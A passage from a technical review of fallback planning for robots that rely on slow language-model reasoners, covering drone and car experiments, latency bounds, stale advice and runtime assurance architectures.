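Sinha and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated delivery drone with four possible landing zones. The drone started from rest about 10 m along its track and flew past two grassy fields near the 8 m mark, then a rooftop and a parking lot near the 3 m mark. It could fly at up to 1.5 m/s in each direction. The planner looked 4 seconds ahead and allowed 1.5 seconds for the model's answer. In each of 500 runs, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random time between 1 and 4 seconds after the start.

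They compared three planners that used the same detector and slow reasoner, and counted how often the drone reached the landing zone the model chose.

| Planner | Plans for fallbacks before the alarm | Allows for the wait | Reached the chosen zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive MPC | no | no | 15% |
| Fallback-Safe MPC | yes | no | 23% |
| AESOP | yes | yes | 100% |

The naive planner looked for a route to a fallback only after the model answered, and by then there was often none. Fallback-Safe MPC had valid fallback plans at every moment, but their destinations could change. In one run, the drone could reach the fields when the alarm came, and the model had those to choose from. The drone kept flying while it waited for the answer, and its fallback plans changed to the rooftop and the parking lot. When the model chose a field, the drone could no longer reach it and came down in an unsafe area.

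The 100% follows from the theorem because the simulation met its main assumptions. The drone received its observations as text, so no camera or object detector could fail, and the simulation treated the model's answer as arriving within 1.5 seconds. The other two planners' poor results are more informative, since the wait was only 1.5 seconds and the drone was moving slowly. They show that having a fallback ready at all times is not enough if the choice of fallback comes later.

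The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, in which the drone stops at the alarm, hovers until the model answers, and then flies to the chosen zone. Fallback-Safe MPC was designed to start its fallback as soon as the monitor fires, but in this test it continued toward the goal until the model answered. A planner that stopped and waited might have reached the chosen zone nearly as often as AESOP, though it would also have come to a full stop for every false alarm. The simulation therefore shows that a planner has to account for the model's delay, but not how much AESOP's shared trajectories improve on stopping.

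In a separate example without the speed cap, the drone averaged about 2.5 m/s, so keeping the fallbacks reachable didn't force it to fly very slowly. The assumed wait of 1.5 seconds was optimistic, though. Sinha and colleagues took that figure from another group's report on querying GPT-4 in a conversational style. When they measured GPT-4 with chain of thought for their own system, it took 18.9 seconds on average, far longer than the planner's horizon.

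### The drone flights

The group then flew a real quadrotor with a downward-facing camera over a floor scattered with objects such as a bicycle tire, a soccer ball and a drill. Its task was to land on a red box, and its fallbacks were to land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. The slow reasoner was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the drone queried over the internet. The group set K to 4.3 seconds based on test queries.

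When the red box was clear, the drone landed normally. When another quadrotor was on it, the fast detector fired, the drone pulled back, and the model sent it to the blue box. When both boxes were occupied, the model chose the holding zone. The drone pulled back from the red box the same way in both cases because the recovery plans were identical until the model answered. In the flight with the unfamiliar keyboard on the floor, the drone slowed down while waiting for the model's answer and sped up again after the model judged the keyboard harmless.

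An onboard computer took an average of 23 milliseconds to solve the planning problem, 25 to detect the objects and 28 to embed their description, so the complete loop could run about ten times a second. No answer from the model took longer than 4.3 seconds in these flights.

The setup was much easier than a delivery flight outdoors because external motion-capture cameras measured the drone's position, its speed stayed below 1 m/s, and a pilot handled the takeoff. Even so, the theorem's assumption of exact dynamics and state failed. The planner's model left out ground effect, the extra lift a drone gets close to a surface, and the motion-capture system had a blind spot above the blue box, where the drone made a small jump upward before it landed. The error did no harm at this speed, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The flights show that the parts can work together in real time, but they included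 too few different situations to estimate how often the system would fail.

### Contingency planning

Engineers kept a second plan ready long before language models were involved. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes a car that plans a nominal path and an emergency maneuver that share the same first command. The second plan can assume different physics, such as a road with less grip. The car "never chooses" between the plans, because every command it carries out suits both. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2021) uses the same design and allows worse path-following when necessary to keep the emergency maneuver safe. AESOP's plans also share a first command, which keeps its fallbacks reachable.

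The longer shared part of AESOP's plans corresponds to what Zheng, Zhang and colleagues call proactive planning. Suppose a car approaches an intersection and can't tell whether an oncoming car will yield. The planner prepares one branch for each possibility, and both branches start with a common *trunk*, because the car can't act on information it doesn't yet have. In AESOP, the missing information is the model's answer, which has a deadline that engineers can estimate in advance, whereas the oncoming driver may reveal their intention at any time.

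The review explains that if the trunk is too short, the branches separate before the uncertainty is resolved and the car may commit to the wrong one. With a longer trunk, the car has to stay compatible with every outcome for longer, so it drives more cautiously. A slow reasoner with a long K makes a robot more cautious in the same way, even when its answers are excellent.

Other planners give the robot several places to go. *Backup Plan Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) defines *backup plan safety* as the ability to complete an alternative mission if the robot has to abort the main one. Lui Sha, who developed the Simplex architecture, co-wrote it. A follow-up, *Backup Plan Constrained Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability* (2023), considers an aircraft that may have to abort its landing at an unknown time. After every step of the main plan,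 the planner considers a diversion to each alternative site. This prepares the aircraft for an order to divert at any time, but the site has to be specified when the order is given. AESOP adds a period after a possible problem is detected and before the robot's destination is chosen.

The planner can also look for the longest possible wait instead of starting from a fixed K. Elango, Sarsılmaz and Açıkmeşe (2025), in *Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization*, use the example of a spacecraft landing on Mars. From high up, the spacecraft has only a coarse picture of the terrain, and a site that looks good may turn out to be covered in rocks. Their method plans a path that keeps as many landing sites as possible reachable for as long as possible. At certain points along the path, the spacecraft must give up one of the sites, but it can keep examining the ground until then. Since waiting uses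 fuel, the planner also limits the trajectory's total cost.

This method suits a robot whose model has no dependable limit on its response time, because the planner can report how much time remains before the next option disappears. But the method doesn't deal with disturbances directly. It computes paths with a deterministic model and relies on the extra time to help the vehicle cope with disturbances.

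### Fail-safe trajectories and backup filters

Self-driving cars often use a stricter scheme with one fallback. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), each new plan consists of a short intended part followed by a fail-safe part that leads to a safe state. The car carries out the intended part only if the whole plan passes a safety check. Otherwise it follows the fail-safe part of its last verified plan. This resembles the switching rule of classic Simplex, but the car checks one specific way to reach safety at each step instead of using a recoverable region computed in advance.

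If the fail-safe plan assumes hard braking, more of the intended movements pass the check and the car has to switch less often, but each switch is unpleasant for the passengers. The 2018 system compromised on braking at 4 m/s².

*Backup control barrier functions* apply a similar idea to single commands. The designer supplies a backup controller and a small backup set B in which it can keep the machine forever. Write φ(τ, x) for the state that the machine reaches after τ seconds if the backup controller takes over in state x. A state x is then acceptable if

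φ(τ, x) is in the safe set for all τ from 0 to L, and φ(L, x) ∈ B,

where L is a fixed prediction time. A filter changes the advanced controller's command as little as possible, and only when this is necessary to keep the machine in acceptable states. For the warehouse robot, the backup controller brakes and B contains the states in which the robot is standing still in front of the wall. The acceptable states are then those with room to stop, as long as L is long enough for the robot to do so. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* names the main advantage of this approach, which is that nobody has to compute a large invariant set beforehand.

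The main drawback of relying on a fixed backup controller is that it may recover from fewer states than the machine could in principle. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) therefore uses pieces of backup trajectories to enlarge the set of acceptable states during operation.

If the robot has only one fallback, such as stopping, a fail-safe trajectory or a backup filter is enough. The robot can start the fallback at the alarm and let the model decide afterward whether to continue. If the model has to choose among several fallbacks, keeping each one reachable at the moment of the alarm isn't enough, as Fallback-Safe MPC's 23% result shows. The check must also cover the time the model spends deciding, by showing that it is safe to follow some common maneuver for K seconds and then execute any one of the fallbacks.

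### Wind and traffic during the wait

The longer the wait, the further unmodeled effects can push a robot from its predicted path. Suppose wind gives a drone an extra acceleration of 0.1 m/s² that its planner doesn't model, and nothing corrects for it. The drone is 0.11 m off its predicted path after 1.5 seconds, 0.92 m after 4.3 seconds, and almost 18 m after 18.9 seconds. AESOP replans from the measured state at every step, which corrects much of the drift in practice, but the proof assumes that the drone is exactly where the last plan predicted. If wind pushes it past the last point from which it could reach two landing sites, the new planning problem may have no solution.

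Research on backup filters has made the most progress with such disturbances. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) requires an additional safety margin along the predicted backup path, so that the real path stays safe even if it deviates. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) and *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extend this with methods that estimate the uncertainty or adapt to it. All three protect the route to a backup set under one backup controller, so they would need to be extended to keep several fallbacks reachable while the robot waits for a model's answer.

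Moving obstacles are harder because they can block a fallback. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers more than 6 m in 4.3 seconds. A planner that prepares for the worst case can't rely on a landing spot if anyone is within that distance of it, and the drone still needs time to reach the spot after the model answers.

Planners for cars keep their fallbacks reachable by computing everywhere other road users could be. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) combines an optimistic plan, which ignores unlikely movements, with a backup plan that avoids every area the other vehicles can reach. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a car follows a "hopeful" plan only if it will still have a safe fallback at the next step, whatever other road users do, including those hidden from view. Otherwise it carries out the fallback from the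 step before. The guarantee holds only if the computed areas are large enough, and the system computes them assuming that people follow traffic rules. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues point out that when others break the rules, a fail-safe maneuver might itself cause a collision.

Robots that share a space can protect one another without sharing their plans. In *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026), each robot has a nominal plan and a contingency plan that start with the same command. The contingency plan stays in an area that is currently safe for that robot and ends in a state where the robot can remain.

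*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) offers the most directly useful method for a robot with a slow reasoner. It uses predictions of the surrounding traffic to compute how long a car can postpone its decision before it loses one of its options. A robot could compare this time with K. If the robot can wait only two seconds and the model may need four, the robot should start a default fallback immediately.

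AESOP keeps several fallbacks reachable for K seconds, but only if the world behaves exactly as predicted. The fail-safe planners and filters tolerate moving traffic or disturbances, but their guarantees cover only the next step or a single backup, not a choice of fallback made seconds later. Combining the two approaches seems possible in principle, since a planner could add safety margins to each of AESOP's recovery trajectories. However, the margins would grow with K, so with a slow model the robot might have no fallback unless it stopped first.

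### Asking the model before the alarm

The wait is shorter if the slow model does most of its work before anything goes wrong. Ganai and colleagues, who include several of AESOP's developers, built FORTRESS this way. Besides preparing its list of possible dangers, the system uses a vision-language model during normal operation to look for suitable fallback goals in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs, and stores their positions.

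On the drone, finding the goals took 5.8 seconds on average and listing the dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model, but both happen before the alarm. After the alarm, the robot only has to check places against the stored list of dangers, which takes about 0.01 seconds, and plan a path to one of the goals, which took 1.28 seconds on average. If the corridor robot had to wait 1.28 seconds, its speed limit would be about 2.6 m/s, compared with 0.26 m/s when it waits for GPT-4 with chain of thought.

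FORTRESS doesn't guarantee that a stored goal is still reachable when the alarm comes. If it can't find a safe path to one goal, it tries others and may run out. The planning time is an average, with a standard deviation of 0.55 seconds, so a robot that relied on it would need a larger K. Ganai and colleagues leave moving obstacles, moving goals and wind to future work. A planner like AESOP's could keep a few of the stored goals reachable, with a K of two or three seconds for path planning instead of twenty for a language model.

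Preparing a model's answers in advance helps only with questions that someone anticipated. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) tested this on a robot arm that uses a language model's judgments about which objects are dangerous near each other. With all eight judgments for a scene prepared, looking them up took less than 0.02 milliseconds. When the researchers removed the judgment about a hot soldering iron and a power drill, the robot had to query the model, which took a median of 2.11 seconds to answer.

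## What if the model's answer is late, out of date or unusable?

AESOP's planner keeps its fallbacks reachable for K seconds after an alarm, but the model may take longer than that. Even an answer that arrives in time is based on the scene as it was when the camera took the picture, and some answers contain no valid fallback.

### Choosing the latency bound

Nobody can prove how long a language model in a distant data center will take to answer, so engineers measure it. Before their drone flights, Sinha and colleagues sent the drone's prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo 500 times. The answers took 3.1 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.85 seconds and a few outliers. The group set K to 4.3 seconds, the 95% quantile, so about 25 of the 500 answers took longer.

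But the theorem requires every answer to arrive within K. If 5% of answers are late and the delays are independent, a drone that raises 14 alarms has about an even chance of getting at least one late answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%). No answer was late during the flights, which Sinha and colleagues attribute largely to how rarely the drone queried the model.

The proof no longer holds once the robot has used up the K steps that its recovery plans share. The next command may be a left turn in one plan and a right turn in another, so no single command suits both. The robot can still carry out any one of the plans at that point, but it has to pick immediately, and AESOP has no rule for picking without the model. Sinha and colleagues leave such a rule to future work.

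A larger K makes late answers rarer. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) timed three Llama 3 models 300 times each on a workstation and used each model's longest time as its deadline, which was 186 milliseconds for the smallest model and 613 for the largest. By the ranking argument behind conformal calibration, the probability that a new query takes longer than all 300 is at most 1 in 301. An engineer who wants 1 in 1,000 needs to time 999 queries and set K by the slowest. A single outlier can therefore slow the robot down permanently. If the slowest answer took ten seconds, the speed limit in the corridor with the two parking bays would fall from 1.1 to 0.5 m/s.

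Such a figure is valid only if later queries resemble the timed ones. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026), a delivery robot queried a model over a 4G connection, and the answers took between 1.7 and 4.5 seconds, depending mainly on the network. Retries can add much more delay. The software in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tried up to ten times when a cloud service refused a request, which is harmless in a text-only test. On a moving robot, the timer must start at the alarm and keep running through any retries.

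Running the model on board avoids the network, but the model's computing time is only part of the delay. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, tested driving models on a full-size vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. One of them, DriveVA, took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, which was within the deadline. But the vehicle also had to wait for the next frame and process the images, so the plan was typically ready 1.50 seconds after the camera took the picture, which was too late.

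An onboard model can also slow down the rest of the robot. In one *EdgePace* (2026) test, a simulated robot tracking a target missed 15% of its sensing deadlines while a language model ran on the same computer. Better scheduling reduced the misses but did not eliminate them. This matters for a Simplex architecture because its verified test and fallback also need fresh measurements.

### When the more accurate model is less safe

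*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (February 2026) compared the speed and accuracy of five open vision-language models on 100 images. The last column below shows how fast the corridor robot could drive if K equaled the model's average answer time. These speeds are optimistic, because many answers take longer than the average.

| Model | Average answer time | Right about what is safe | Right about what is unsafe | Corridor speed limit |
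|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 2.2 s | 83% | 67% | 1.9 m/s |
| Llava, 13 billion | 2.7 s | 0% | 0% | no usable answers |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 4.1 s | 91% | 85% | 1.1 m/s |
| Llava, 34 billion | 6.0 s | 49% | 56% | 0.8 m/s |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 26.6 s | 77% | 73% | 0.2 m/s |

Qwen3-VL was by far the slowest because it reasons at length before answering, yet it was less accurate than the larger Gemma model. The choice between the two Gemma models depends on the deadline. Assuming the smaller one always answers in time and the larger one's delays are unrelated to its errors, the larger one must meet the deadline at least 79% of the time to give more correct and timely warnings, because 0.79 × 85% is about 67%, the smaller model's accuracy. The larger model takes 4.1 seconds on average, so it would probably fall short with a three-second deadline. It would do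 even worse if it took longest over confusing scenes, where its extra accuracy matters most.

Shortening the answers can also make them worse. When the researchers stopped the larger Gemma model from writing out its reasoning, its answer time fell to 2.8 seconds, but it was right about what is safe only 61% of the time and about what is unsafe 77% of the time. In the harbor scenes of Christensen and colleagues, the best model took 16.1 seconds to choose a path, which may be fast enough for a drifting boat but probably isn't for a delivery drone. People accepted its choice in 68% of the scenes. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning took 6.7 seconds, and people accepted its choice in 60%.

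Choosing a model by its benchmark score can lead to failure on the road. In Huang and colleagues' road tests, the two models with the highest scores both missed the 1.2-second deadline, and neither completed any of its five trips on a 143-meter route. The three models that met the deadline completed 14 of their 15 trips. Delay may not explain both failures, since one of the two models missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds. The other, DriveVA, was late with every plan. These models steer the car rather than trigger a fallback, but a model that triggers a fallback also has a deadline to meet.

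Many tests don't show the effects of delay because the simulator pauses while the model computes. *RT-Safe* (2026) ran the same tasks with the simulated world paused and with it running. Agents completed over 90% of the difficult tasks either way, but the share they completed without a safety incident fell from 19.8% with the world paused to 0.7% with it running. Collisions rose twelvefold, mostly because of contacts while the model was computing. Recent models also do worse in real time. According to the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 changing tasks in one benchmark with the world paused, and 17 in real time. On the computer tasks in *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), pausing raised GPT-6 Luna's pass rate from 6% to 30%.

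### What the robot does when time runs out

A timer can limit the wait for the model's answer, but the designer also needs a rule for what the robot does when time runs out. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* says systems rarely specify one.

One option is for the robot to pick a default at the alarm from the fallbacks that the planner is keeping open. If there is no valid answer after K seconds, a timer passes the default to the planner as if the model had chosen it. The planner then always receives an answer within K seconds, so AESOP's theorem applies however slow the model is, and the designer can set K without predicting the model's behavior. With K at 4.3 seconds, about 5% of alarms would end in the default. A designer who wants a faster robot can choose a shorter K and accept more defaults.

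Using a default fallback when the model's answer is late is safe only if the timer and the planner keep running when the program waiting for the model freezes. The default must also suit a hazard that the robot has not identified. If the fire is at the default landing site, the drone will land in it, even though the proof that the drone reaches its recovery set still holds. Once the robot has committed to the default, it may pass the last point from which it could reach the other fallbacks, so it should follow a late answer only if the planner can still find a route to the fallback the model chose.

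Holding position keeps more options open. If the corridor robot stops in front of the two bays, it can still use either one a minute later. Christensen and colleagues' boat holds position and notifies its operator if the model times out or returns a malformed answer. The rule is safe if the robot has room to stop and can stay where it is, and if nothing dangerous will reach it there. A hovering drone also has to leave while its battery can still cover the longest route to a landing site. "Holding" has to be defined for each robot. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must stop trying to put down a bottle but keep gripping it.

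The robot can also keep following its last verified plan. This is safe if the plan ends in a state where the robot can remain, the world still matches the assumptions behind the check, and the check covered the hazard that caused the alarm. The last condition usually fails for semantic hazards. For example, an air taxi may have verified only the position and speed of its rooftop landing before it detected smoke, and if it keeps to that plan, it will land on a burning roof. The robot should therefore keep the part of the plan that leads to a fallback, not the part that leads to its goal.

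Following an old plan is also very different from repeating an old command. Huang and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with the SimLingo model. Whenever a plan missed a 500-millisecond deadline, the car repeated its last command, and it collided on 80% to 90% of the routes. In another test, they froze the camera image for up to three seconds at a time but let the model replan with the car's current speed and position, and the collision rate stayed close to normal. A robot that follows an old plan can still correct drift, whereas one that repeats a steering command keeps turning after the bend has ended.

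The rule for late answers can also cover unusable ones, and the robot may be able to query the model again before the timer runs out. Software that tries to repair unusable answers is risky. Peng and colleagues' program accepts a bare number in place of the required format, which is reasonable. But if the number matches none of the paths shown to the model, the program tries to use it as a row number in the table of paths. The robot could then follow a path that the model did not choose. In a safety function, it is better to reject such an answer and apply the timeout rule.

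### Answers that describe an old scene

An answer can arrive within K and still be wrong by the time the robot acts on it. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) gives an example from the video game Snake. A model chose to turn left, which was safe in the picture it had received. The answer took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moves every 667, so the snake advanced one square before turning and hit a deadly object.

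AESOP's theorem accounts for the robot's movement during the wait, but not for changes in the scene. If the model sends the drone to the blue box and another drone lands there during the wait, the algorithm doesn't check the box again before committing the drone to it. An outdated all-clear is easier to correct, because the fast detector resumes its checks as soon as the robot returns to normal operation.

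The picture can also be much older than the model's response time. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* recommends measuring its age from when the camera captures the scene to when the action takes effect. On Huang and colleagues' vehicle, DriveVA took about 1.5 seconds to produce a plan, but the picture used for the current plan was typically 2.26 seconds old because the car followed each plan until the next was ready.

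To measure how much delay a car could tolerate, the group also held back the plans of a fast model that had completed all its trips. The car still finished every trip with an extra delay of 0.5 or 1 second, but with 2 seconds the safety driver had to take over in both trips. Only the delay differed, so this is good evidence that old information alone can cause failures, although the limit applies to one car at up to 4 m/s on one quiet route.

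### Discounting old advice

Peng and colleagues' delivery robot uses old answers but doesn't follow them automatically. Five times a second, a fast planner proposes 64 paths for the next four seconds and scores each one between 0 and 1. Once a second, a vision-language model receives the camera image with the 18 best paths drawn on it and chooses one. By the time the answer arrives, the robot has moved and the planner has proposed new paths.

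The software converts the chosen path to the robot's current position, removes the part the robot has already passed, and measures the average distance dᵢ between the rest and each new path i. It then picks the path with the highest value of

Sᵢ − λ · exp(−Δt / 5 s) · dᵢ / 0.3 m,

where Sᵢ is the planner's score, Δt is the age of the advice and λ, normally 1, sets the model's influence. Paths that differ from the model's choice lose points, but they lose fewer as the advice gets older.

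Suppose one new path is on average 0.3 m from the model's choice and another is 1.5 m away. Fresh advice gives the nearer path a 4-point advantage. After five seconds the advantage is still about 1.5 points, and since the planner's scores differ by at most 1, the old advice still determines which path is chosen. The group therefore prefers a version called probability fusion, which turns the planner's scores and the model's preferences into probabilities and takes a weighted average. The model's weight starts at 75% and falls to 44% after 2.7 seconds, the median response time on the robot, and to 28% after five.

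In simulation, the robot reached its goal in over 80% of runs with the scoring formula and about 78% with probability fusion, even when every answer was five seconds late. A robot that followed each old path until the next answer arrived almost never succeeded once the delay reached four seconds. The group then drove the real robot on five sidewalk routes at up to 0.5 m/s and counted how often a person had to take over.

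| How the robot used the model's choice | Takeovers per 100 m |
|---|---|
| Ignored it and followed the planner | 3.49 |
| Followed the old path until the next answer | 8.15 |
| Followed the old path, with a new query every second | 4.40 |
| Followed the new path closest to the old one | 1.74 to 2.18 |
| Scoring formula | 1.31 |
| Probability fusion | 0.87 |

Acting directly on old advice was worse than using no model. Most of the improvement came from matching the advice to a new path, without any discount for age. The last two methods did better, but they also use the planner's scores, so the discount's contribution can't be determined from the road test. In the simulation, turning the discount off made the robot slightly more accurate. Peng and colleagues point out that their simulated model always gives correct advice about a world that doesn't change, so the simulation can't show the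 benefit of discounting old advice.

The discount can fail because age is a poor measure of whether advice is still right. If a child steps onto the path half a second after the picture, the scoring formula still gives the advice 90% of its weight. A warning that the path ahead is flooded may be correct for hours, but it loses almost two-thirds of its weight in five seconds. As a warning fades, control returns to the planner that failed to recognize the hazard. After a hard limit of five seconds, the robot either stops or follows the planner alone with cautious stopping, which still relies on the planner's judgment.

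The planner used by Peng and colleagues is a trained network, and nobody has proved that its paths are safe. They still call any choice by the model "safe by construction", on the grounds that the planner proposes only paths that avoid collisions. If a verified test removed every path that could take the robot out of its recoverable region, the robot could use discounted advice to rank the rest without weakening the state-based guarantee. A semantic warning would still have to stay in force until a newer picture justified dropping it.

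## Is the fallback maneuver itself safe in the scene that triggered it?

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over, its fallback maneuver after a collision. The operator, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, commissioned two reports. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed the Quinn Emanuel report with California's utilities commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a timeline.

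| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven car in the next lane hits the woman at 21.7 mph (35 km/h), which throws her toward the Cruise car's lane |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over with her underneath, and reaches 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
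| Within 5 s | Remote operators connect to the car, which is still moving |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, in which it slows down |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The woman survived. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found three errors behind the decision to drive on. The car failed to detect where she was, misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and was wrong about its own position. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m). So a simple check on the car's motion limited the harm, although the car never recognized that someone was underneath.

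The usual safety proof would not have prevented this. Suppose Cruise's engineers had proved that the car could always reach the curb without hitting any obstacle it was tracking. The car was no longer tracking the woman, so if the way to the curb was otherwise clear, the proof would still have applied to the pullover. Any Simplex architecture can fail like this, because a fallback runs when something has gone wrong in the scene or in the robot's perception of it, which is when the scene description the proof relies on is least trustworthy.

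The industry calls the goal of such a maneuver a *minimal risk condition*, but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, not necessarily one with minimal risk. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car stay still until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, and that it wait briefly for remote help. The Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second before moving. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

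### Checking each backup plan at runtime

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* replaces the advance proof of the baseline controller with checks at runtime, so that controller can be a neural network, or even faulty. Each control step works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller adds more commands to it, which together form a complete backup plan.
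3. The decision module predicts where the plan leads, including what happens if the robot repeats the last command forever. If every state along the way is in the safe set, whatever the disturbances, the module stores the new plan. If not, or if the check takes too long, it keeps the old plan.
4. The robot carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module removes that command unless it is the only one left.

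When the warehouse robot is 1.25 m from the wall, the proposed plan is to hold 2 m/s for one more period and then brake. This would stop the robot 5 cm from the wall, so the module stores the plan and the robot drives on. At 1.05 m, the same kind of plan would end in a collision, so the module rejects it and the robot carries out the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake. It stops 5 cm from the wall, as it would under the classic rule, but nobody had to compute a recoverable region first.

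The proof assumes only that the decision module is correct and the initial plan is safe. The stored plan is always safe from the current state, because the module replaces it only with another safe plan, and after the robot carries out the plan's first command, the rest of the plan is safe from the new state. Safety therefore doesn't depend on what the two controllers output. Poor controllers do make the robot less useful, because if the module rejects every new plan, the robot stays safe but never does its job.

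The paper tested this in simulations of F-16 aircraft flying toward the center of a circle. The baseline controller consisted of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. When the module checked the networks' plans against a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen. In another simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle and all reached their targets, although the module rejected new plans ten times.

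Since the theorem allows any source of backup plans, a language model could also propose them. A bad proposal would not invalidate the state-based guarantee, and if a proposal came late, the robot would keep its old plan.

However, the check covers only geometry. A plan passes if a known model of the robot's dynamics predicts that the robot will stay within limits on quantities such as position, speed and distance. The paper's example of a safe plan for a car is to steer to the side of the road and stop, which is what the Cruise car tried to do. Its example for a drone is to fly to the closest emergency landing site, but that site might be on fire. The invariant recovery sets in AESOP's planner have the same limitation, because they show that the robot can stay in a place but not that the place is free of semantic hazards.

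Adding a semantic check to the decision module is not enough to keep the fallback safe. In the proof, a safe plan stays safe while the robot carries it out because the check has already allowed for every disturbance, but a semantically safe plan can become unsafe when the scene changes. For example, a roof can catch fire a second after the module has stored a plan to land on it. If a semantic trigger then rejects every new plan that leads to the roof, the module keeps the stored plan, which also leads there. The robot therefore has to recheck its stored plans as the scene changes, and it needs somewhere else to go.

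### Letting models propose the destinations

FORTRESS, the system by Ganai and colleagues, gives the robot many possible destinations by collecting fallback goals, along with a list of dangers, before any alarm. Molmo, a vision-language model, marks the goals in the camera image, and a depth camera turns the marks into positions. An embedding model then takes another 4 to 5 seconds to set a threshold for each danger.

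For a danger φ, such as "High Temperature", let D_φ(x) be 1 minus the cosine similarity between the phrase and a description of everything near place x. A small D_φ(x) means that the place resembles the danger. The threshold Δ_φ is the largest value that at least a share 1 − α of the known safe descriptions reach or exceed. The system marks x as dangerous if

θ_φ(x) = Δ_φ − D_φ(x) > 0.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Δ_φ is 0.60. A roof with flames on it might have a distance of 0.45 from "High Temperature", so θ_φ is 0.15 and the roof is off limits. A roof garden with a distance of 0.70 has a θ_φ of −0.10 and stays available, unless another danger on the list rules it out. Each danger adds false alarms, so if each threshold rejected 2% of safe places, ten thresholds could together reject up to 20%.

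When the alarm comes, a *reach-avoid planner* looks for a path that reaches one of the stored goals and avoids all the marked areas. Formally, it minimizes the highest value of θ over all points on the path and all dangers, including collisions with ordinary obstacles, and accepts the path only if that value is at most zero. In practice, it approximates this by growing a tree of short, random path segments from the robot's position, discarding those that enter a marked area, until a branch reaches the goal. If it finds no path, it tries another goal. Only these steps happen after the alarm, because the model queries, which can take more than 15 seconds, are already finished. Checking a place takes 0.011 seconds and planning takes 1.28 seconds on average.

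The marked areas match the real dangers better with some embedding models than with others. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous scenes caught and the share of safe scenes passed, so guessing scores 50%. The boat and car scenes were synthetic, and the third set came from a walking robot in a room under construction.

| Setting | Best of three embedding models | Worst of the three | Best generative model, asked directly |
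|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 97% (Voyage AI) | 72% (Qwen2) | 83% (o3-mini) |
| Car | 90% (OpenAI) | 78% (Qwen2) | 86% (o4-mini) |
| Walking robot | 90% (Qwen2) | 66% (OpenAI) | 87% (o3-mini) |

In every setting, the best generative model, asked directly, did better than the worst embedding model, but it is an option only if the robot can wait for the answer.

The list of dangers also matters. When the group replaced it with the word "Safe" and measured how close each scene was to that word, balanced accuracy fell to between 50% and 63%. Longer lists of up to 50 dangers generally improved the results on drone scenes without causing many more false alarms. This supports the group's premise that most dangerous scenes fall into a limited number of general categories, at least for synthetic scenes.

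The group then tested the complete planner in the CARLA simulator, with a drone that had to land on a roof. Some roofs had people, fire trucks or traffic cones on them. FORTRESS found a safe plan in more than 90% of the runs, and in the others every roof had something dangerous on it. A planner adapted from AESOP, which avoided collisions but did not check what was on the roofs, sent the drone close to a fire truck and to a rooftop party. A third planner kept 4 m away from every detected object, harmless or not, and often found no plan at all. The comparison with AESOP shows the value of checking the destination, but AESOP's designers had assumed that people would choose the fallback sites in advance.

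In one demonstration, a real drone landed on a roof garden rather than on a model roof that was on fire, one with a ladder and caution tape, or one with two parked vehicles. This shows that the parts work together on hardware, but one flight isn't enough to estimate how often they fail.

Ganai and colleagues also prove a theorem about the flight itself. No robot follows its planned path exactly, so the planner adds a margin around each hazard that is larger than the greatest possible tracking error. It also plans in short steps, because a straight line between two safe points can cross a dangerous area. For example, if the drone has to stay 1.5 m from a hazard and can stray 0.1 m from its path, the planner could keep waypoints 1.7 m away. With the 0.5 m goal radius used on the hardware, steps shorter than 0.4 m would then satisfy the theorem, and the drone's planner used steps of 0.1 m.

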